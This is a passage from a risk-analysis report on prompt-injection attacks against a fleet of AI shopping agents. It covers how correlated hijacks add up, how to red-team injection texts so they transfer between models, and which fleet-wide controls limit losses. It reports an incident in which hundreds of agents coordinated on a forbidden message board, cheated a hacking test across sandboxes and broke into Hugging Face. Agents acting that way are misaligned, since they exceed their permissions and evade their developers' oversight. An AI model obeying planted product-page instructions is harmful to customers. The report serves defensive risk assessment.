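*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. The agents wrote programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed a first test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.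 Among pairs of programs from different agent systems where both had failures, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. A common cause was that programs calculated the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Other studies support this. Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

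This research makes it more plausible that one text could work on many models, but it is weaker evidence than the attack experiments. Models that make the same mistake about circles may not share a vulnerability to planted instructions. Testing on random inputs can also make a shared weakness look negligible. The programs failed together on fewer than one random input in 2,000, which an engineer might accept, but an attacker who could choose the input would use one of those 429 failing inputs every time.

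### Agents that influenced one another

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents did the same forbidden thing at once. While taking a test of hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. Three researchers for METR, which evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also reports that the agents ran in separate sandboxes, but within four hours had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test.

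The 58% of agents that joined (700 of 1,200) can't be used to estimate how many shopping agents would obey a stranger's product page. Nobody had planted an instruction, and the agents persuaded and helped each other instead of separately reading one page. The number that joined therefore depended on who had already joined and what they had posted. The shopping agents have no such board. The incident is still evidence against the idea that separate sandboxes make agents behave independently, and it shows that hundreds of agents can take part in something their developer has forbidden.

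### Testing the company's own fleet

None of these studies used the shopping company's agents, so the company will have to run its own test. It should keep the wording of each text fixed and vary everything else, as the fleet would:

1. Write about 200 texts, including some that give instructions and some that imitate trusted data. Let the testers improve them on a copy of the agent for as long as a determined attacker might, then freeze the wording.
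2. Choose test customers from real records, with the personal details removed. They should differ in what they want to buy, their budgets, their languages and what their agents have saved from earlier sessions.
3. Put each text on a copy of a product page and have 20 customers' agents read it. Count an attack as successful if the payment service receives the order, whatever the agent tells the customer.
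4. Take the five texts that worked most often and try each of them on 200 customers who weren't in step 3, one run for each customer.
5. Use the result for the best of the five as s. Keep the average over all the texts too, but don't use it for the worst case.
6. Run steps 3 to 5 separately on model A and model B, then try the best texts for each model on the other without changing a word. This gives the transfer rate in both directions.

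Step 4 uses new customers because a text can do well on the first 20 agents by luck. If all 200 texts worked on 5% of agents, about three of them would fool four or more of the first 20, giving an apparent success share of at least 20%. On 200 new customers, their share would fall to about 5%. A text that fooled 80 of the 200 would have a measured share of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 47%.

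The company should rerun the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the page reader, because a text that failed before the change may work after it.

Reading the page more than once may make an agent more likely to be hijacked. If an agent has a 10% chance of obeying the injection each time, independently, it has a 65% chance of obeying at least once in ten readings. But if 10% of agents always obey because of what their customers asked for, and the rest never do, the share that obeys stays at 10% however often they read the page. The company can find out which case is closer by having some test agents read the page ten times in separate sessions.

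A reassuring result would be hard to interpret because an attacker may try more texts than the testers did. Suppose one in every 200 texts that a skilled attacker might write works on most of the fleet. A test with 200 texts has a 37% chance of including none of them, while an attacker who tries 1,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. The company can use the test to show that s is high, but to show that s is low it would have to argue that its testers searched at least as hard as an attacker would.

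The shopping company hasn't run this test yet, so it assumes that s, the share of agents that obey a text the attacker has already tried out, is 40%, and it labels the figure as an assumption. It uses the same figure for both models, so it also assumes that the text transfers. The figure is a little below the competition's repeat rate of at least 50%, to allow for customers who want different things and for an attacker who knows less than the participants did. A reviewer could reasonably argue for 20% or 80%. If the page stays up for 6 hours and about 5,200 agents read it, 40% means 2,080 hijacked agents. If the company had used an average success rate of 1%, it would have expected 52.

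## Add up the harm across the fleet

Multiplying the company's figures for the four quantities gives the loss from a particular attack. To judge whether that loss is acceptable, the company also needs to know how often such attacks happen and whether hijacks come a few at a time or all at once. It can't tell whether hijacks cluster from the average loss, because two fleets with the same average can have very different worst months.

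### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose, as in the example of the separate cloud roles, that each of the 20,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked, independently of the others, but that this is now the chance for each month. If a hijack lasts less than a day, the company again expects 20 hijacked agents and a loss of at most $4,000, now every month. The number of hijacked agents varies little, staying between 10 and 32 in about 99 months out of 100.

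The company can treat this as a running cost. Suppose instead that each month there is a 0.1% chance that a single event hijacks every agent.

1. Each agent still has a 0.1% chance of falling in a given month.
2. The expected loss is still at most 0.1% × $4 million = $4,000 a month.
3. In 999 months out of 1,000, on average, the company loses nothing. In the other it loses $4 million.

The two fleets differ in expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1% of months. In 1,000 typical months, the second fleet's ten worst include one that costs $4 million and nine that cost nothing, so its expected shortfall is $400,000. In each of the first fleet's ten worst months, attackers hijack about 33 agents, and the average loss is about $6,600.

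| | Agents fall independently | All agents fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a month | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss that 99% of months don't exceed | $6,200 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of months | $6,000 | $80,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of months | $6,600 | $400,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of months | $7,300 | $4 million |

The second row is value at risk, a common measure in finance. It ranks the fleets in the wrong order here, because an event with a 0.1% chance lies beyond the 99% mark and so doesn't count.

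Expected shortfall can also be misleading. In any month the company will lose either nothing or $4 million, so setting aside $400,000 would not save it. The figure also depends heavily on the fraction of worst outcomes it averages. The company should choose that fraction before calculating, since it could otherwise pick the worst 5% and report $80,000.

### The plain worst case and the scenario product

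Methods for calculating the fleet's total harm differ mainly in how much data they need. The simplest is N × b, the number of agents multiplied by the per-agent limit, which gives $4 million. The total can't exceed this, whatever the attackers or models do, as long as the payment service enforces the limit and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each agent. If the company could lose $4 million in a day and keep operating, it could skip the other methods.

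If it couldn't, the next step is to describe one attack and multiply in the reach and the success share. Take a tested text on a busy product page that the marketplace removes after 6 hours. With 30% for R and 40% for s, the total is

20,000 × 30% × 40% × $200 = $480,000

The 30% figure for R is a simple product that ignores repeat visits. Correcting for them lowers R to 26% and the loss to about $416,000. But if each reading gives the agent a fresh 40% chance of obeying, repeat visits cause some additional hijacks, and the loss is about $452,000. The simple product doesn't underestimate the loss in either case, because 6,000 readings that each succeed 40% of the time can't hijack more than 2,400 agents.

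Both inputs are uncertain, so one figure isn't enough:

| | s = 20% | s = 40% | s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page up for 6 hours (R = 30%) | $240,000 | $480,000 | $960,000 |
| Product page up for 24 hours (R = 70%) | $560,000 | $1.12 million | $2.24 million |
| Price-search server (R = 100%) | $800,000 | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |

The lower rows assume that an agent that resists the text once will always resist it. If each reading instead has an independent chance of hijacking the agent, the middle figure for 24 hours rises from $1.12 million to about $1.5 million. With the price-search server, more than 99% of agents would have obeyed after ten calls with a 40% chance each time, and the total would return to nearly $4 million. The $200 limit starts to free up again after a day, so a longer attack can exceed that total.

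Multiplying averages from different attacks is a mistake. Suppose half of all attackers are careful, with a reach of 50% and a success share of 70%, and the other half have 10% for both. Multiplying the averages, 30% and 40%, again gives $480,000. But the careful attackers hijack 35% of the fleet and the careless ones 1%, so the average attack hijacks 18% and costs $720,000. The company can avoid this error by estimating both shares for one specific attack.

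A company can defend a harm estimate made by multiplying a scenario's inputs if it has measured those inputs or labelled them as assumptions, and if it presents the result as the harm that attack would cause. The estimate isn't a forecast for next month, because it doesn't include the probability that the attack will happen.

### The beta-factor method

Reliability engineers put probabilities on shared failures. A nuclear plant has backup pumps in case one fails, but a flood or a maintenance mistake can stop them all. If each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000 when needed, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. The beta-factor method attributes a share β of each pump's failure probability to causes that disable the whole group, and the rest to causes that affect only that pump. If β is 10%, a common cause stops both pumps about one time in 10,000, so losing both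 is about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

For the shopping fleet, an engineer would assign a share β of each agent's 0.1% monthly chance of failure to events that hit every agent.

| β | Expected loss in a month | Average loss in the worst 1% of months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,000 | $6,600 |
| 1% | $4,000 | $10,500 |
| 10% | $4,000 | $46,000 |
| 50% | $4,000 | $204,000 |
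| 100% | $4,000 | $400,000 |

A common share of only 10% makes the worst months about seven times as expensive without changing the average. The company would therefore need a good estimate of β, which takes a lot of work in the nuclear industry. According to a report from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' event reports and equipment failure records for failures with a common cause, classify them, and estimate the parameters from the resulting database.

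Nobody has a database like that for hijacked agents, and one company's records can't replace it. Suppose attackers hijack about 240 agents separately in a year. If no event hits the whole fleet that year, the company's estimate of β is zero. If one does, it accounts for 20,000 of the year's 20,240 hijacks, and the estimate is 99%. At the true value of 10% in the table, a fleet-wide event would happen about once in 800 years, so an estimate from any realistic period of records will be far too low or far too high.

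The method also can't represent an attack that hijacks only part of the fleet. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, from a manual for reliability software, explains that the beta model covers only single failures and the failure of the whole group. The attack on the product page hijacks 12% of the agents, so counting it as a failure of the whole fleet would overstate its harm about eightfold. The manual's alpha model allows for partial failures by giving separate probabilities that exactly two items fail, exactly three, and so on. That is practical for four pumps, but not for 20,000 agents unless the company groups the possible counts into a few broad ranges.

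The beta-factor method is defensible for accidents that hit everything and that several fleets have recorded. The company could use it for a faulty software release that makes every agent order twice. It would be a poor choice for the planted page, even with better data, because an attacker, unlike an accident, can look for the fleet with the weakest defenses.

### A common-shock model

The most demanding method gives the shared event its own probability and size, and lets agents differ in how exposed they are. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply this method to fleets of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the views are their own. The paper is preliminary, and they describe fitting the model to real deployments as the central open problem. Its parameters are illustrative and don't describe any actual fleet, so the paper is useful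 for the structure of its argument.

They write the loss from agent k as

L_k = a_k × J + ξ_k

J is the shock. It equals M if the common event happens, which it does with probability p, and zero otherwise. The loading a_k is the agent's exposure to that event, and ξ_k is whatever the agent loses for reasons of its own, with an average of μ. If the loadings average 1, the expected loss per agent is M × p + μ. Nagaraj and Lee prove that as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

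M × p / q + μ

where q is the fraction of worst outcomes, such as 1%, and p is no larger than q. The proof has four steps:

1. Average the losses over all the agents. The result is J times the average loading, plus the average of the agents' own losses.
2. As the fleet grows, the agents' own losses average out and settle at μ. One agent's bad month offsets another's good one.
3. J is the same number for every agent, so averaging it over more agents leaves it unchanged.
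4. The event happens in a share p/q of the worst outcomes, so J averages M × p/q there.

Step 3 is why adding agents doesn't dilute the shared part. The earlier example shows the effect, with M = $200, p = 0.1%, q = 1% and no separate losses in the fleet that falls together:

| Number of agents | Loss per agent in the worst 1% of months, independent | Loss per agent in the worst 1% of months, together |
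|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.96 | $20 |
| 2,000 | $0.66 | $20 |
| 20,000 | $0.33 | $20 |

The expected loss is 20 cents per agent in every row. As the fleet grows, the loss per agent in the independent column falls towards 20 cents, while in the other column it stays the same. The total loss for a fleet whose agents are hijacked together therefore grows in proportion to its size, from $2,000 with 100 agents to $400,000 with 20,000.

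In Nagaraj and Lee's own example, which uses abstract units, the expected loss is 0.18 and the formula gives 0.75 for the worst 5% of outcomes. When they simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents, the result settled at 0.752. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation assumes a common shock, so it can't show whether a real fleet has one or how large it is.

The company sets M to the average loss per agent in its earlier scenario, which is 30% × 40% × $200 = $24. With p at 0.1%, the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of months is $2.40 per agent, or $48,000 for the fleet. The model adds only the probability p to the scenario product, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the company can estimate p.

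The loadings matter when agents don't all depend on the same thing. If an event affects only model A, the 15,000 agents that run on it have a loading and the other 5,000 have none. Two suppliers may still share a dependency, as with the price data. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes a similar case in insurers' software, where several vendors may build on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt).

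Even a real split can leave the expected shortfall unchanged. Suppose models A and B each face an independent event with a 0.1% chance per month, one costing $3 million and the other $1 million. The months with either event all fall within the worst 1%, so the average loss across those worst months is still about $400,000. But the largest loss from a single event has dropped from $4 million to $3 million. The company should report that figure next to the expected shortfall, because a company with $3.5 million in the bank would survive a $3 million loss but not a $4 million one.

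In a further version of the model, the agents respond to each other. If each adds a share λ of the others' average loss to its own, the fleet's average loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). The shopping agents never exchange messages, but they might still respond to each other through the marketplace if its search results favour products that sell well. The first hijacked orders would then push the planted page up the results, where more agents would read it. If λ were 0.2, the $480,000 would become $600,000. This feedback enlarges a common shock but doesn't create one if λ is constant.

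Nagaraj and Lee also show that a fleet in which no two agents share a model can still have a common risk if its agents rely on each other more when conditions are bad. They note that this increased reliance is an assumption that experiments would have to test.

The common-shock model is defensible when something outside anyone's control sets off the event and there is a record of how often it happens. It is also a fair way to work out what follows from an assumed p. When an attacker decides whether the event happens, the value of p needs its own justification.

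### A larger fleet is a better target

Nagaraj and Lee argue that p depends on the size of the fleet when the attacker is deliberate, whereas the model so far holds p constant. Their attacker chooses between a target shared by a whole fleet and a single small target. The gain from attacking the shared target grows with the number of agents, but the effort required does not. This fits a planted page well, since writing it takes the same effort whether 200 or 20,000 agents will read it.

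Measured in money, the attacker prefers the fleet once N is larger than

(C + P − c + v) / m

where C is the cost of attacking the fleet, P the expected penalty for doing so, c the cost of the small target, v the gain from it, and m the gain per agent in the fleet. Suppose the attacker keeps all the money, so m is the $24 from the scenario. Finding a text that works costs $30,000, and the risk of prosecution is worth another $20,000 to the attacker. The alternative is to trick one wealthy customer out of $5,000 at a cost of $1,000. The threshold is then ($30,000 + $20,000 − $1,000 + $5,000) / $24, or 2,250 agents. A fleet of 1,000 isn't worth the trouble, while one of 20,000 offers a profit of $430,000. (The costs are invented.)

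Above the threshold, the attacker in the model also tries harder as the fleet grows. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the cost of effort rises with the square of the attack probability, so the attacker's best choice of p is proportional to N until p reaches 100%. If the shopping company doubled its fleet, both p and the loss from an attack that hijacks every agent would double. The expected shortfall for the worst 1% of months would rise from $400,000 to $1.6 million. A company that assumed a fixed p would predict $800,000.

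The exact fourfold rise depends on the assumed shape of the cost, which nobody has measured. The claim that there is a rise is more convincing, though the attacker's gain may not keep growing with the fleet. An attacker who suddenly sells 20,000 gift cards has to cash out before a bank freezes the account, so their takings could level off while the customers' losses keep rising. Nagaraj and Lee allow for this by treating profit-seeking attackers differently from those who want to cause disruption. A disruptive attacker doesn't need to cash anything in and may care little about the cost.

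### The chance that at least one agent falls

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attacks on a group of agents succeed, which can be mistaken for a measure of the total harm across the group. OpenClaw is a system that people run on their own machines and that lets language models execute commands. The attacks were tested on one agent and then on several, with 800 trials for each number of agents. With one agent, 24% of trials ended in a compromise. With seven agents, and a rule that the system carries out an action if any one of them proposes it, 86% did.

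Jamshidi and colleagues explain the rise with the formula

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for one agent and n the number of agents. This formula assumes independence, and they describe each added agent as an independent opportunity for the attacker. With p = 24% and n = 7 it gives 85%, very close to the observed 86%. If the seven agents had always fallen together, the figure would have stayed at 24%.

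A second experiment doesn't fit that account. When the system carried out an action only if at least half of the agents proposed it, the attack still worked in 48% of trials with seven agents. If each agent independently had a 24% chance of being hijacked, a majority would be hijacked in only about 6% of trials. Correlated failures could raise that to at most 42%, because an average of 1.68 agents would be hijacked per trial and a majority takes four. Either the agents were easier to hijack in a group than alone, or the trials weren't comparable. So although the study's best-known figure fits the formula, the study is weak evidence that agents fail independently.

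More importantly, the 86% is the chance that the system performs at least one unauthorised action, not a measure of how many agents were hijacked or how much they lost. The same measure would mislead the shopping company if it compared its two fleets. If the agents are independent, at least one of the 20,000 is hijacked in practically every month, and the expected loss is $4,000. If they are all hijacked together, the chance of at least one hijacking is 0.1%, but the loss when it happens is $4 million. A company that minimised this chance would choose the second fleet, even though a single attack on it can ruin the company.

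The chance that the injection hijacks at least one agent is the right measure when the attacker needs only one, as when every agent holds the same key or shares a role in a cloud account. When the harm grows with each hijacked agent, the company needs the whole probability distribution of how many agents the injection hijacks.

### Does an attack have a probability?

The 0.1% a month used so far is invented, and the company would struggle to defend it. If it has gone twelve months without a fleet-wide attack, the chance of one could still be up to 22% a month, at the usual 95% confidence. To support 0.1% from experience alone, it would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without such an attack. Pooling the records of 250 companies would provide that much experience in one year, but only if their risks were independent, and companies that use the same models and marketplaces can't assume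 that.

Past data may also be a poor guide to next month's risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts dependence on a few AI providers with hurricanes and pandemics, which have external triggers and do damage that grows with their measurable intensity. Attackers, however, can change their methods whenever better tools appear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites the release of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how one release can change the risks by giving agents new capabilities, even if the model has no flaw. A frequency estimated before such a release may no longer apply after it.

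Nagaraj and Lee's deeper objection is that an attacker chooses the probability of the shock after looking at the defences, whereas a company could in principle measure the probability of an accident. They also argue that the record of past incidents is biased, because most attackers want money and choose small, easy targets. The few who would strike a whole fleet rarely appear in the data, yet they account for all of the worst outcomes. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month of an attack that costs $4 million, and that the company otherwise loses less than $10,000. The average loss in the worst 1% of months is then exactly $4 million, however carefully the company has studied its small losses. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that stress tests should impose scenarios instead of fitting them to history.

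This is persuasive, but the company needs some estimate of probability to decide how much to spend on this risk and how much on ordinary fraud. Saying "it could happen" doesn't help, because that is true of both. People do make useful judgements about deliberate acts. A security team that knows criminals are selling tools for this kind of attack, or that its agents' spending limit has just doubled, should be able to say that an attack has become more likely. Such judgements are legitimate if the company labels them as judgements and doesn't state them more precisely than the evidence allows.

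The company can also state how much would be lost if an attack happened. Nagaraj and Lee note that financial regulators and economists do something similar for banks. One measure, SRISK, estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the market crashed, without predicting a crash. For the shopping fleet, the company could state that a prompt injection it has tested would cost customers about $480,000 if placed on a busy product page that stays up for 6 hours, and that no attack can take more than $4 million from them in any 24 hours. A reviewer can check both figures without guessing what criminals plan to do.

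A conditional loss can cause needless alarm, since almost any system looks bad if you assume an attack succeeds. It helps to work out how likely the attack would have to be to change a decision. The company already accepts $73,000 a year in routine refunds. A $480,000 attack would add more than that to the average annual bill if it happened more than about once every six and a half years, which is roughly a 15% chance each year. Managers who can't say whether the chance is 3% or 8% may still agree that it is below 15%.

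That comparison covers only the average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a common weakness can disrupt many agents in a narrow window of time. The company would therefore have to pay the $480,000 at once, whereas claims for toxic pollution can arrive over decades. So the company also needs to know whether it could find $480,000 in the week after an attack, which doesn't depend on the attack's probability.

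## Set limits for the whole fleet and decide what each is worth

In the company's scenario, a tested text sits on a busy product page for 6 hours, 30% of the agents read it, 40% of those obey, and the attack costs $480,000. Most controls reduce one of the terms in N × R × s × b. A cap on combined spending instead limits their product.

| Control | What it changes | Loss from the page attack if the control works |
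|---|---|---|
| None | | $480,000 |
| Cap of $700,000 a day on the fleet's unapproved spending | The total | About $400,000 |
| Removal after 1 hour instead of 6 | R | $80,000 |
| Staged release of updates | N, for faulty updates only | $480,000 |
| Half the readers on a model that obeys 10% of the time | s | $300,000 |
| Separate groups of agents | How far one hijack spreads | $480,000 |
| Gift-card orders held for 2 hours | b | $320,000 |

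Staged release and separate groups do nothing against this attack, but they limit other attacks. In its argument, the company should rely on a control only as far as it has evidence that the control works against someone trying to defeat it.

### A cap on combined spending

A fleet-wide cap is a limit on the combined actions of all agents, enforced outside them. The shopping company can put one in its payment service, which already handles every order that counts towards the $200 limit. Before paying, the service adds the order to the fleet's total for the past 24 hours. If the sum exceeds the cap, it refuses the order or asks the customer to approve it.

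The cap has to leave room for legitimate purchases. Suppose the agents ordinarily spend $300,000 a day without approval and spent $600,000 on last year's busiest day, so the company sets the cap at $700,000. On an ordinary day, an attacker can take about $400,000 before the service stops the orders, so the cap barely affects the page attack. It helps more against text planted on the price-search server, which would otherwise cost $1.6 million. It also lowers the plain worst case from $4 million to $700,000, and that limit holds whatever the attackers or models do.

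Nagaraj and Lee note that trading desks already enforce hard limits at the gateway that all orders pass through, because nobody can undo a completed trade. But a limit on the size of each order, like the company's $200 limit, doesn't cap the fleet's total. To do that, the gateway has to keep a running total of all orders. A company that buys a payment product should ask whether its limit applies to the whole fleet's spending, because a limit per agent, card or customer is only another b.

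Keeping an accurate total is hard because a payment service runs on many servers. If two servers read the same total at the same moment, both may approve an order when the cap has room for only one. If the servers share their totals once a minute, the fleet can overshoot the cap by whatever it spends in a minute, which is about $1,300 in the page attack. But if 8,000 agents obey a text from the price-search server within the same minute, the servers could approve every order and overshoot the cap by as much as $1.6 million.

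The company can avoid this with a single counter that reserves the money before any server pays, but no purchase can go through if the counter fails. Alternatively, the company can give each of four regions its own $175,000. The regions then don't need to communicate, but one may run out during a local sale while the others have money to spare.

Engineers can test either design much as they test the $200 limit. They send 20,000 test orders of $200 through all the regions at once, starting from a total of zero, and count how many the service approves. If it approves more than 3,500, the cap isn't really $700,000. (Like the $200 limit, the cap misses purchases that don't go through the payment service.)

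An attacker can also use up the cap on purpose, so that the service refuses honest orders. This takes about 2,000 hijacked agents on an ordinary day, when $400,000 of the cap is unused. A tighter cap is easier to exhaust. Suppose the company also caps gift cards at $40,000 a day, and honest customers buy $10,000 worth. The attacker can then steal only about $30,000 in gift cards, but needs just 150 hijacked agents to stop everyone else from buying them. The attacker may not have to complete a purchase, because an order can hold its reservation until the agent cancels it. In Dongol's calendar example, an injection used up a one-message budget in the same way.

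For this reason, once the fleet reaches the cap, it's better to ask customers to approve their orders than to refuse them. Approving takes a few seconds for customers who want the order. Customers asked to approve a gift card they never wanted can decline and report it, which also helps the company notice the attack.

### Faster detection and removal

Each hour that the page stays up costs $80,000, so removing it after 1 hour instead of 6 saves $400,000. No other control in the table saves as much against this attack. But that hour has to run from when the first agent could read the page until the last order that any agent places because of it.

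Google Cloud published timings for its June 2025 outage, which TechRadar reported in *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within 10. After about 25 minutes they had a "red button" ready to disable the faulty part, and within 40 they had applied it everywhere. Three quarters of that time came after they knew the cause. A shopping company that stopped the attack in 40 minutes would lose about $53,000, but it would probably take longer to notice the problem, because a customer may not look at a card statement for weeks, whereas users notice an outage immediately.

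The company could test its claim of an hour with a drill:

1. Someone outside the response team posts a product page at a random time, including nights and holidays, with the marketplace's permission. It tells agents to order a $1 item from a shop the company owns.
2. Several hundred test accounts, set up to browse as customers' agents do, come across the page. The staff on duty get no warning.
3. The staff use only what the company controls. They block the page in the page-reading tool, delete stored copies from the price-search server and refuse payments to the seller. They can't count on the marketplace to act quickly.
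4. The clock stops at the last order, including any from agents that had saved the instruction in their notes.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that responses will be fast enough. If five drills in a row finish within the hour, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 20 straight successes it could be as high as 14%, and it takes 59 to bring that limit below 5%. A company that has run only a handful of drills should use its slowest time to estimate losses. If one response in ten took the full 6 hours, the expected loss would be $120,000 instead of $80,000, and the worst case would still be $480,000.

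How often the company checks its orders also matters. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average time to detect an attack is half the interval between checks, plus the time for as many checks as the company needs to be confident. If it needs three, hourly checks take 3.5 hours on average and ten-minute checks take 35 minutes. In the model, a check is equally informative however short the interval. But a ten-minute count includes only a sixth as many orders as an hourly one, so in practice the company would gain less.

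Some attacks don't change what the company measures. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations without recording their targets. If an attacker redirects the same number of operations from a scratch copy to the main code, adding more of these monitors won't help detect it. In the shopping fleet, a monitor that counts dollars would probably miss the $3 licence-key scam that Zscaler found, while one that counts orders per seller would show hundreds of orders going to an unknown shop. That monitor could still miss an attacker who runs many shops and redirects agents to them for the headphones their customers asked for.

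Better detection may also push attackers towards methods it doesn't cover. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable method and an undetectable one, with diminishing returns to each. If the two are equally rewarding at first and returns grow with the square root of effort, the attacker splits the effort evenly. If better detection then halves the reward from the detectable method, the attacker puts 80% of the effort into the undetectable one. Harm from the undetectable method rises by 26%, but total harm falls by 21%. Better detection is still worth having in this example, but the company can't assume that attacks it doesn't detect will stay as rare as they were.

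Whether the hour is worth paying for depends on how often attacks happen. If one like this came every ten years, saving $400,000 each time would average $40,000 a year, which is less than a night shift costs. A company that couldn't raise $480,000 in a week might pay for the night shift anyway.

### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a few agents first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This lowers N for faults that arrive through the update channel. Suppose the company has updated 200 agents by the first day, 2,000 by the second and all 20,000 by the third, and a faulty update makes every agent waste its full $200 a day. If the staff stop the release at the end of the first day, the loss is $40,000. If they stop it at the end of the second, the loss is $440,000, and by the end of the third it is $4.44 million.

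The outage of 19 July 2024 shows what can happen without stages. CrowdStrike sells security software whose "sensor" runs on customers' computers. The company explained the failure in two reports, CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024):

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of detection rule. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
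2. The tests and the first four sets of rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did check the 21st input. Its validator, a program that checks rules before release, assumed the sensor would supply 21 inputs and passed the rule.
4. The sensors tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, on Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The crashed computers were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to be back online.

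CrowdStrike released its sensor software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also keep some of their computers one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules through a separate, faster channel without stages, because it treated them as configuration data and wanted to respond quickly to new threats. It released the July rules partly because it trusted the validator and partly because the earlier rules had caused no trouble. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing rules in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage, and let customers choose when to receive them.

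These are the company's own accounts, but they describe its mistakes in detail and agree on the main point. The shopping company should therefore roll out in stages anything that changes its agents' behaviour, including system prompts, tool descriptions and filter rules as well as software. It also shouldn't treat a run of harmless updates as evidence that the next one is safe, because it may be the first to use a faulty part.

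The Google Cloud outage shows that staged releases can fail too. Google had added a feature to Service Control, a service that checks requests against quotas and other policies. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the new code went out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because it needed a policy change to trigger it, so the release didn't test it. Google made such a change two weeks later, and the code failed because it lacked proper error handling.

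The shopping company can test its own rollout stages by putting a known, harmless fault in an update and seeing whether anyone stops the update at the first 200 agents. This is better evidence about accidents than about attacks, because someone who tampers with an update can have it do nothing until every agent has it.

Staging also conflicts with fast removal. While the page attack is under way, a new filter rule that blocks the text saves $80,000 an hour, so three days of stages would be far too slow. The company could instead test an urgent rule on 200 agents for ten minutes before sending it to the rest. This delay would add about $13,000 in losses but would catch a rule that immediately breaks every agent.

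### Using several models

If half the agents that read the page run on a model that follows the text only 10% of the time, s falls from 40% to 25% and the loss falls to $300,000. This assumes that the attacker wrote the text for the first model and didn't adapt it to the second. But the attacker can test a text on both, and attacks often transfer between models, especially from a more resistant model to a less resistant one.

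The company therefore has to find the text that does best on the mixture. Suppose its testers have three texts:

| | Model A obeys | Model B obeys | Average over the readers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text for model A | 40% | 10% | 25% | $300,000 |
| Best text for model B | 15% | 60% | 37.5% | $450,000 |
| Text written to work on both | 35% | 45% | 40% | $480,000 |

If the testers had tried only the first text, they would have credited the second model with saving $180,000, but it saves nothing against the third text. The attacker could do better by putting the best text for each model on the same page, if the two texts don't interfere. That would raise the average to 50% and the loss to $600,000, which is more than if the whole fleet had stayed on model A.

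So adding a model can make the fleet less safe. If the company moved half its readers to a model that obeyed the original text 80% of the time, s would rise to 60% and the loss to $720,000. The company might increase its risk this way without realising, for example by moving some customers to a cheaper model. A second model still helps if model A's provider has an outage or releases a bad version, but that benefit needs a separate estimate.

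The company could instead use the second model to check the first, and place an order only if both agree. With the first text, both models would obey 4% of the time if their failures were independent and at most 10% if they weren't, for a loss between $48,000 and $120,000. With the text written for both, the loss would be between $189,000 and $420,000. Before relying on the lower figures, the company would have to measure how often both models obey the same text for the same customer. The check is stronger if the second model is given only the customer's request and the proposed order, because the attacker then can't use the page to give it instructions.

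### Dividing the fleet into groups

Separation limits attacks that spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet in which each hijacked agent hijacks β others on average, through links such as shared tools. If β is below 1, an attack that starts with one agent dies out after a few more. Above 1, it can spread to a share S of the fleet, where S is the positive solution of

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

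With β = 2, S is about 80%, or 15,900 of the 20,000 agents. If the company divides the fleet into four groups with no links between them, an attack that starts in one group can reach only about 4,000 agents. The maximum loss falls from about $3.2 million to $800,000. (The formula assumes a very large fleet with random links.)

This limit applies to each starting point separately. An attacker who plants a text in two groups can reach 8,000 agents, and one who plants it in all four can reach all 15,900. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the protection depends on how hard it is to get into each group separately. They recommend giving each group its own credentials, identity system and suppliers, and they think separating groups that share credentials does almost nothing against an attacker with several targets.

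Every group in the shopping fleet reads the product page, so the company should count its four cloud accounts only as a limit on what a stolen execution role can reach. To confirm that the limit works, its engineers could use one test agent's credentials to try to reach an agent in another account.

A β below 1 isn't entirely safe either, because an attacker can try to raise it. If β is 0.8, a text that passes between agents 25% more easily would bring it to 1. So the company should estimate β with its best attack texts instead of ordinary messages.

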